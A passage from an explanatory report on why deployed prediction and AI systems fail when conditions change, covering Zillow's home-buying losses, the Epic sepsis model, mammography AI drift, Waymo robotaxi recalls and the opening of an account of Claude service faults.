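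Investors who sued Zillow blame its managers. Their lawyers' *Brief in Opposition* (Hagens Berman, 2026) alleges that Zillow was losing houses to rival bidders and in March 2021 started a secret initiative, Project Ketchup, to catch up. Managers allegedly added up to 7% to the algorithm's prices. A district court's summary of the allegations, which Zillow Group (2026) attached to its appeal to the Supreme Court, adds that purchases then more than doubled in one quarter. According to the summary, Zillow also cut the work it gave contractors and their pay. Many contractors then took on less work or none, so unrenovated houses piled up. These delays would also have made the forecasts worse, since a house that waits longer for repairs sells later than planned.

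Zillow denied fraud. Its lawyers called the programme a business decision whose risks the company had disclosed (quoted in Wolfe, 2026, *US Supreme Court won’t hear Zillow’s bid to escape investor class action*). The lower courts ruled only that investors could sue as a group and did not decide why Zillow overpaid. In October 2026, three weeks after the Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the case (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). If a court approves the settlement, there will be no trial to establish the facts.

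The sharp rise in purchases fits higher offers better than larger random errors, as in the table, but it doesn't show whether managers or the pricing model raised the offers. Zillow had credited the growth to better pricing models and strong demand, and a model that had become too optimistic would also have attracted more sellers. The size of the loss doesn't settle this either. Adding 7% to a $400,000 price costs $28,000, close to the average loss per house, but 7% was the maximum addition alleged. Barton also said the observed pricing error reached 7% in some instances, and an error in the price paid could include both a bad forecast and a manager's addition.

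Separating the effect of the forecasts from that of the managers' additions would require the algorithm's original price for each house, the amount managers added and the resale price. If the original prices were close to the resale prices, the additions caused most of the loss, but if the original prices were already too high, the forecasts did. Both may well have contributed, because adding to every offer is much riskier when the forecasts are unreliable.

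Google and Zillow had both tested their models on data from before people could respond in this way. Google's old search records came from a search page without the new suggestions, and once its model was in use, changes to the page altered what people typed. For Zillow, past house sales could show how close an estimate came to the market price, but not which owners would accept it as an offer, and so which errors would cost the company money.

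## Why does medical AI fail after a change of hospital, patients or equipment?

Hospital records, like search logs and house sales, partly reflect people's decisions. A doctor who suspects an infection orders tests and antibiotics, so a prediction model that uses the record can base its predictions on the doctor's suspicion as well as the patient's symptoms. This has complicated the long debate over the Epic Sepsis Model, one of the most widely used prediction tools in American hospitals.

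### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Epic Systems sells electronic record software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. Its sepsis model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score at which the software alerts staff. Epic built the first version using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

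In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they called the first independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction model. They used 38,455 stays in their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, about 7% of which involved sepsis. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the model had an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation. It raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis.

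An alert from this model roughly doubled the odds that a patient had sepsis (33% sensitivity ÷ 17% false-alarm rate), whereas the invented alarm in the first section multiplied them by 8. Many of the correct alerts also gave staff no new information, because the patients had already received timely antibiotics. Only 183 of the 2,552 sepsis patients had an alert and had not already received them.

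Epic replied that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital needs to do before it uses the model. The company also said that Michigan's threshold, a score of 6, was fairly low. According to Epic, that would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, but ward doctors and nurses would do better with a higher threshold. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would also have missed more than the 67% of sepsis cases that the model already missed. It would not have changed the AUC, so tuning could have closed the gap in AUC only by changing the scores themselves.

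MedCity News (2021) reports that independent researchers at University of Colorado Health found Epic's model more accurate than the early warning score they were then using. Both results can be true, since a weak model may still be better than an older method.

### Which patients had sepsis, and when?

Epic and the Michigan team also disagreed about what the model should predict. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and set its onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Billing habits differ between hospitals and even between departments. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of the CDC and Medicare, and left out scores from after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said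 Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults in the same hospital system, which measured how much the timing matters. When the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. When they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, the figure fell to 62%. When they counted only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a standard test for infection in the blood, it was 53%, barely better than guessing.

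The move to a new hospital may explain little of the gap between Epic's figures and the model's results at Michigan, although an editorial published with the 2021 study suggested that a model that succeeds in one place or period may not suit another. The model did about as well at Michigan as Epic said it would if one also counts the scores it produced after doctors had become suspicious. The first version was probably never as good at early warning as its published figures suggested. The change that mattered was from testing on complete records to use at the bedside, where a warning helps only if it comes before the doctor has noticed the problem.

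A model can also depend on how often staff test patients. Noori and colleagues studied BEACON, a system at the University Hospital of Bern that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care. Its risk estimate fell as the hours since a patient's last laboratory test increased, even for patients who got worse within the next eight hours. Nobody at the bedside could see this, and it was discovered only because the hospital recorded every prediction. If a ward tested its patients less often, BEACON's risk estimates would presumably fall even if the patients were no safer.

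### More alerts from fewer patients

The Covid-19 pandemic changed the mix of hospital patients within weeks. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, because nurses reported getting far too many alerts. The university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* quotes Singh saying the number had come to feel "untenable".

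In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked whether the nurses' impression was right and whether other hospitals had seen the same thing. They applied Michigan's threshold of 6 at 24 hospitals in four health systems, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals' data by the date of each one's first Covid-19 case.

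| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35% and daily alerts rose by 43%.

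Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were no longer there. Their absence would raise the share of patients with an alert, but it can't raise the number of alerts. If none of the missing patients had ever triggered an alert, there would have been 953 alerts a day, and the share would have been 14% (953 ÷ 6,634). The rest of the rise, from 14% to 21%, must have come from new patients with higher scores or from higher scores among the patients who would have been there anyway.

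This does not mean that the alerts had become less accurate. The hypothetical alarm from the first section sounds 114 times per 1,000 patients in the group with little disease and 170 times in the group with more. Staff get about 50% more alarms in the second group, but each alarm is more than three times as likely to be correct.

The accuracy of the alerts could also have fallen. Covid-19 can cause fever, fast breathing and organ failure without the bacterial infection that most hospital routines for sepsis assume, so an alert might pick out a dangerously ill patient and still prompt the wrong treatment. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so we can't tell from their figures whether it fell. Michigan had a good reason to pause the alerts either way, because a ward can respond to only a limited number each day.

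### The same model in different hospitals

Differences between hospitals did matter in a nine-hospital comparison described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The comparison covered more than 800,000 patient encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. The Epic model did worse where sepsis, cancer and patients with several illnesses were more common. Its AUC was 0.54 and 0.56 in the two hospitals with the most sepsis, where it occurred in about 12% of encounters. The two best results, both 0.72, came from hospitals where sepsis occurred in 4% to 5% of encounters.

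A higher rate of sepsis can't lower the AUC by itself. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems, which would mean the model was least useful in the hospitals that needed it most.

The Epic sepsis model also performed poorly in emergency departments. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested its first version in two county emergency departments. It caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

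In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined the published tests of Epic's prediction tools. The sepsis model's average AUC was 0.65, well below Epic's range. Chance explained almost none of the variation between sites, so the average is a poor guide to what any one hospital should expect.

Some tools lost little accuracy when they moved to new hospitals. Epic's index for patients who are deteriorating averaged 0.80 in the company's own tests and 0.79 in outside tests. Its model for predicting readmissions fell slightly, from 0.73 to 0.70, but its index for end-of-life care fell from 0.89 to 0.76. A move to a new hospital is therefore a reason to test a model again, since the size of any drop can't be predicted from the move alone.

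Responding to the review, Epic said that most of the studies were of its first-generation models and that its current sepsis model adapts to each site, as quoted in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*.

### A version fitted to each hospital

Epic released that second version in 2022. It learns from each hospital's own past patients and uses a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). These changes address two of the main criticisms of the first version.

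The changes to the sepsis model seem to have worked. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, in Michigan, Oregon, Georgia and Ohio. They ran the old version silently alongside the new one to compare the two on the same patients. The AUC improved at every site, ranging from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one. When the researchers counted only the scores from before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUCs were still between 0.80 and 0.90.

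The sites still differed a good deal. The table shows the score at which an alert would catch 60% of sepsis cases and the results at that score.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases too early for a reliable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

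A hospital can't safely copy another hospital's alert threshold. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and probably far fewer. A hospital with a higher AUC can also have a smaller share of correct alerts. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but its alerts were correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

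The last row of the table reflects an easily overlooked operating condition, the speed of the hospital's laboratory. In the first hour after a patient arrives, the model needs the result of a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, and Epic advises hospitals to ignore the model's scores until that result is in. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria before the model could give a reliable score. If a hospital's blood counts began to take an hour longer, the model would miss more patients even though neither the model nor the patients had changed.

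False alerts also remain common. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found an AUC of 0.86 for the second version, but six false alerts for each correct one. All four health systems had fitted the model to their own patients before they switched it on, so Wong and colleagues couldn't say how well it works without that step. According to Epic, 95 health care organisations were using the second version in August 2025 and more than 100 were still using the first.

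### A new test kit and a software upgrade

New measuring equipment can alter a model's input even when the patients stay the same. At Clalit, the Israeli provider from the first section, the model's input kept drifting for 18 months after the switch to a new blood-test kit in March 2023.

The likely reason is that Clalit defined the input as each patient's most recent lactate dehydrogenase result, however old. Patients who had not been retested kept a value from the old kit, so the new measurements entered the model's data a few patients at a time. A chart of each day's laboratory results would probably have shown a sudden step in March, but Clalit was monitoring the model's inputs, where the change was gradual, and its system raised the alarm in the middle of the year.

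Noori and colleagues estimated the new kit's effect by rerunning the model for every third month from June 2023 to September 2024, once with the kit's uncorrected values and once with corrected values. The model had 47 other inputs, and its scores changed little.

A model that reads images has less protection, because a change in equipment can alter the whole input at once. Researchers in Aberdeen saw this when they tested Mia, a commercial AI program that reads mammograms (breast X-rays), on 55,916 examinations from the Scottish screening programme between 2016 and 2019. Mia gives each examination a score from 0 to 1 and recommends calling the woman back for more tests if the score reaches a threshold.

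Mia's maker, Kheiron Medical Technologies, had trained it on images from several manufacturers, including the one that supplied Aberdeen, but nobody had evaluated it on this model of machine. It ranked the images very well, with an AUC of 0.95. At the company's preset threshold, though, it would have called back 48% of the women, compared with the 5% the radiologists had called back. About one in 61 of the women Mia would have called back had a cancer that the screening had found.

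The company then used local data to set a higher threshold, and a second problem appeared. Mia's recall rate jumped on each of four mammography machines, on a different date for each. The dates matched an upgrade of the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8% and 13% before the upgrade and between 24% and 39% afterwards. Mia itself had not changed. A change in the women screened is an unlikely explanation, because it would not have affected each machine on the day of its upgrade.

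The upgrade had no noticeable effect on the radiologists' decisions. The first of the two who read each image called back between 4% and 7% of women each month before the upgrade, and between 3% and 8% after it. The researchers used stored images, so Mia's extra recalls affected no patients, but in a live service a routine update by a different supplier would have roughly tripled the number of women called back.

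The remedy was to use two thresholds, 0.27 for images taken before the upgrade and 0.43 for images taken after it. With these, Mia would have called back 13% of women and found 277 of 303 cancers, compared with 261 for the first radiologist.

Two thresholds were enough because the upgrade had mostly pushed the scores upwards. Suppose a healthy woman's score rises from 0.20 to 0.35 and that of a woman with cancer from 0.60 to 0.75. The woman with cancer still ranks higher, so the AUC is the same, but a threshold of 0.27 now flags both women. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked at Kheiron, warn in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* that a new scanner or an update to image software can shift scores in this way even when a model's AUC is stable. They propose a program that compares the spread of scores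 before and after such a change and rescales the new scores to match the old ones.

This method can be used before anyone knows which of the new patients have cancer, but it relies on the patients being much the same as before. If cancer really had become more common among the women examined on one machine, matching their scores to the old pattern would hide part of the increase.

The problem persists in newer systems. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past examinations from five British screening services. The AI caught 54% of cancers, compared with 44% for the first human reader. The researchers then ran it on live cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect patient care. The new data differed from the old, and they had to reset the AI's decision threshold.

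### Dim photographs and telltale X-rays

Google had encountered a related problem years earlier with an AI system that looks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. The system had performed about as well as eye specialists in the laboratory. Starting in late 2018, nurses in 11 Thai clinics used it on their patients.

The system was designed to reject any photograph too poor to judge. Google researchers who observed the nurses reported in 2020 that it had rejected 21% of the 1,838 images from the first six months. Many clinics had no room they could darken properly, so the photographs came out dim or blurred. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if a nurse could see nothing wrong. Slow internet connections also made patients wait longer.

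This failure was safer than those of Mia and the sepsis model because staff knew at once that something was wrong. It wasted time and journeys but did not lead to wrong diagnoses. The system later did well in a larger study at nine primary care sites in Thailand, published in 2022. It detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, while the specialists who checked the same images detected 85%.

Poor image quality remains a particular weakness of AI readers. AuntMinnieEurope's *Mammographic image quality impacts performance of AI more than radiologists* describes an experiment in which researchers added blur, noise and contrast faults to 80 mammograms and gave them to 13 radiologists and two commercial AI systems. The AI systems' performance was affected more than the radiologists'.

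A model can also learn too much from a picture. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained image-recognition networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays, using 158,323 images from three sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University's hospitals. No hospital was using these models, but the experiment shows unusually clearly why a good test result at one hospital may not hold at another.

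A network trained to detect pneumonia in images from Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUC of 0.93 on new images from the same two places, but only 0.82 on images from Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the images from NIH and Indiana. Another network, trained to identify which hospital an image came from, was right more than 99.9% of the time, helped by details such as the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the picture.

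Knowing the hospital is almost enough to do well on the first of those tests. About 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Given a random pair of images, one with pneumonia and one without, it ranks them correctly about 73% of the time (0.92 × 0.80) because of the hospitals alone. In another 25% or so of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and a guess is right half the time. That gives an AUC of about 0.86 without any medical knowledge, the same figure the researchers calculated. The shortcut doesn't help in Indiana, where all the images come from one hospital system.

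A model can fail even when it can't use the hospital as a clue. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a network to recognise Covid-19 in chest X-rays from a single institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set of patients and 0.67 on a second set from the same place. The second set ran until January 2022, almost a year longer than the first, so it may have included a different mix of patients and of disease.

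When several things change at once, it can be hard to tell which one caused a failure. *The silent trial* describes a model that reads ultrasound images of children's kidneys to identify an obstruction. Its developers first ran it on new patients without showing anyone the results, and its performance dropped sharply. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old instead of 61, and more of them had the obstruction on the right side. The images also looked different, even after the same preparation. When the team gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney as extra inputs, the AUC improved only slightly and the other measures did not change. This made the difference in the images the more likely cause.

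## What made driverless cars fail at dark signals, closed lanes and flooded roads?

One company's driverless taxis all run much the same software, so a weakness can show up in every car that meets the same conditions. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 US cities. Between September 2025 and November 2026, its cars had trouble with dark traffic lights, stopped school buses, flooded roads and closed freeway lanes, all of which human drivers sometimes meet too.

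### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. Sometimes a car first sends a request to the company's remote assistance staff to confirm that it is safe to cross, and it waits until somebody answers.

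Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless ride services in the state:

- From about noon, its cars met dark signals and crossed them without notable trouble.
- At about 3 pm, Waymo began to bring some cars back because its own facilities had lost power.
- At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above the usual number, and staff took longer to answer.
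- At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to the depot.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blacked-out area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car then drove on by itself, and in the rest somebody had to retrieve it.

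Waymo points out that the count includes stops unrelated to dark signals, such as those caused by gridlock, other drivers' erratic behaviour or a crowded merge, and that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car had needed help. In its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published a few days later, the company said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, more than three quarters of the crossings would have involved no long wait.

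Waymo had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and it says the step worked in smaller outages. Normally, cars send requests for help at different times and for unrelated reasons, so a fairly small team can answer them promptly. A large power cut can cause hundreds of cars to send requests at once, and the backlog grows for as long as requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. The waiting cars probably made the backlog worse by adding to congestion, which causes further stops.

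So the precaution depended on an unwritten condition, that only a limited number of cars would need it at once. Waiting is also safe for one car, because other drivers can usually get round it, but it is much less safe when cars are waiting at junctions all over the same district.

Waymo does not explain why the surge came five hours into the outage. The sun sets just before 5 pm in San Francisco in late December, so darkness may have lowered the software's confidence at unlit junctions. Heavier evening traffic could also have caused the surge.

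### What the city saw

On 2 March 2026, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors held a hearing about the power cut. According to a summary by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage. At least three cars got in the way of emergency crews. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and fire crews found their way blocked at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

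The summary also gives the number of stalled robotaxis as more than 1,500. That seems to be the number of stops rather than cars, since only 829 cars were in the area and they averaged about two stops each.

City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold at least once. Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its hotline responses. Like the backup unit on Ariane 5, the hotline was vulnerable to the same event as the system it backed up.

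The two accounts hardly contradict each other on the facts. By Waymo's count, most of the stops resolved themselves. The city's evidence concerns a few cars in particularly bad places, and the average is of little use for judging those. But the company's judgement of the day changed. In January it told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that needed new rules. At the hearing in March its representative Sam Cooper said, "Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard."

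Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that it can act sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. Outsiders can't easily judge whether this is enough for a larger outage or a larger fleet. At the hearing, the company declined to say how many remote staff it has per car, when it would increase its capacity, or how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

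### Water on a fast road

The power cut overwhelmed the people behind the cars. In San Antonio, Texas, four months later, the problem was in the driving software.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), says the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The water swept it into a creek. The sensors had worked, but on faster roads the software could respond to a flood by slowing the car without stopping it.

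The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, with driving systems produced from March 2022 onwards. So the weakness may have been in the cars for years before one of them encountered deep water on a fast road.

On the day of the accident, Waymo restricted when and where its cars could drive, using weather-related controls and map changes. This made a car less likely to encounter a flood but did not correct how it would respond to one. Waymo was still working on a final remedy, which NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter of 11 May, required the company to describe in an amended report.

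Nine days after the letter, more than 2 inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour. According to Claims Journal (2026), another empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road and got stuck. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (AJC, 2026) that the flooding came before any flash flood advisory. The temporary remedy therefore depended on someone predicting the flood before the car reached it.

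Waymo told AJC that only one car in Atlanta needed recovery and "a handful" of others were delayed. An AJC videographer was in a Waymo that got stuck three times, and a 20-minute trip took her two and a half hours. The company halted service in five cities because of the flood risk, as TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports, and later resumed it in Atlanta.

### Closed freeway lanes

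Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025, after its cars had driven on California's freeways for years. The following spring, the cars started entering lanes that road crews had closed.

| Date in 2026 | Events | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April, Phoenix | 6 | Drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones |
| 18 May, San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Drove between cones into lanes with active construction |
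| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Entered closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Entered closed freeway lanes |

The spring figures come from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the signs. In the Bay Area, Waymo says, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway, or both. If the software prioritised the other hazard, a car could detect the cones and still drive between them.

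Twelve of the 13 spring events happened on two days. Human drivers miss closures too, but it would be odd for seven drivers from one company to do so in one region on one day. Cars that run the same software can easily repeat each other's mistakes, because whatever caused the first car's error is still there when the next car arrives.

Waymo restricted freeway driving after each set of events. It updated the software in June, and all 3,871 recalled vehicles had the new version by 29 June. The new version was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. Freeway service began to return on 25 June.

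On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. It briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

From 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite the company's corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Before its cars can return, Waymo must show that they can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. The company then suspended freeway rides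 in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but continued to test there with a trained specialist in the car.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. Rivers reports that each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns the 11 closed-lane events of October and November, which caused no collisions or injuries. That recall has no final remedy yet, so for now the cars stay off freeways.

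The other recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision involving a car that had followed an officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. A human driver knows that an officer's order to wait still holds when a lorry passes in front of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software for this fault on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

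### A courtesy to school buses

The school bus fault began with a software update. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. From September 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove past it.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this problem to a combination of two software features. The first, meant to keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses, had been in the software for some time without causing the problem. The second, introduced in a release dated 20 August, changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move off to get out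 of the way.

The update itself caused this regression. Waymo released it widely in mid-September, and the first known event occurred on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. They sent out a fix between 5 and 17 November, and the later recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

School bus incidents continued after Waymo said it had updated the software. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more in November. Some of these might have involved cars still waiting for the update, but that can't explain the incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, which the NTSB is investigating.

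On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the correction was adequate. Most of the incidents the regulator had counted happened after the correction was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026).

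### Did the fixes fail?

Most of the incidents came after the fix, but that share depends partly on how long each period was. The faulty release was in broad use for about two months before Waymo finished correcting it, and almost a year then passed before NHTSA announced its inquiry. If there had been 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the ten months after it, 60% would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate fell from 10 to 3.

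Those numbers are invented, and the real ones are not public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) reports that the regulator's filing conceals the total. Even the real monthly counts would not be enough to judge the correction, because they also depend on how many stopped school buses the cars met. It would be more useful to compare the share of stopped buses that Waymos passed illegally before and after the correction.

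A fix can also work as intended but solve only part of the problem. A car might pass a school bus because the software calculates that it is in the way, because the cameras miss the stop arm, or because a later release has introduced a new error. Waymo corrected the first cause and made other improvements to how its cars behave near school buses. If the January incidents had a different cause, the correction was sound but too narrow. To identify the cause, investigators would need to know what the software detected and calculated in each incident, which NHTSA has set out to determine.

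Waymo's record since March is weaker evidence of improvement than it appears, because American schools are mostly closed in summer and a car can pass a school bus illegally without anyone issuing a citation.

There is more evidence for the freeways. Waymo's June recall report lists 13 events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. After the update, there were 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The fleet had grown by nearly a fifth since the spring, and the cars may have driven many more freeway miles, so the rate per mile could have fallen. I would conclude little from the similar totals, because the spring period starts and ends with an event, which makes its rate look higher.

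Even so, the autumn events show that the June software update did not fully fix the problem. In May Waymo had restricted freeway driving until it could find and address the root causes, and then let the cars return. Either it had not found all the causes, or its tests of the update did not include closures like those the cars met in the autumn. The update may still have kept cars out of some closures, but nobody knows how many they would have entered without it.

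### A low crash rate and a shared weakness

Waymo's overall safety record is very good. Its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries, according to company figures quoted in Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. By December 2025 they had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus fault or the closed freeway lanes, so the recalls don't contradict this record. Separately, NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California.

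A crash rate leaves out much of what went wrong. A car that blocks an ambulance has not crashed, and a car that passes a stopped school bus adds to the crash rate only if it hits someone. The rate is also an average over all the miles the cars drive, nearly all of them on dry, open roads with working signals, so even a serious weakness that appears only in floods would barely change it.

An average also doesn't show whether failures come one at a time or all together. Suppose 1,000 cars each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting stuck at a junction on any given day. If they fail independently, about one gets stuck each day, and more than five get stuck on the same day less than once in four years. If they all share a weakness and meet the conditions that expose it on one day in 1,000, the average is still one stuck car a day, but all 1,000 get stuck on the same day.

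Real fleets fall between these extremes. On 20 December most of the crossings went smoothly, and the cars that stopped were in different places. But the stops were concentrated in one part of the city on one day, when the fire brigade and ambulances were also busy. A city that planned for Waymo's average day would have had too few people to move the stopped cars.

Shared software also has an advantage, because a company can correct every car at once. Waymo applied its flood restrictions to all 3,791 vehicles on the day of the San Antonio accident, and nobody could retrain that many human drivers in a day. The update that introduced the school bus fault reached the fleet the same way.

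## How can a language model service get worse when the model is unchanged?

Companies that run language models can also change their product for every user at once, and often they change something other than the model. Training sets the numbers that make up a model, and these stay the same until the company releases a new version. But a chatbot or coding tool contains a lot of ordinary software besides the model.

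The company runs copies of the model on many servers, and a routing program sends each request to one of them. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), a sampling program picks one, and this repeats until the answer is complete. The model doesn't retain the conversation between requests, so the product stores it and sends it again each time, along with the company's standing instructions (the "system prompt"). A setting controls how long the model reasons before it answers.

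A fault in any of these parts can look to a user just like a worse model. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), an essay for software developers, calls the software between the model and the user the "runtime layer" and warns that its settings can change without users noticing.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published detailed accounts of two such episodes, one in August and September 2025 and one in March and April 2026. Outsiders can only partly check these accounts because they can't inspect the company's servers.

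### Three overlapping faults in 2025

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three separate faults.

On 5 August, some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 started going to the wrong servers. Anthropic had configured these servers for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once, and they gave worse answers to short requests. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

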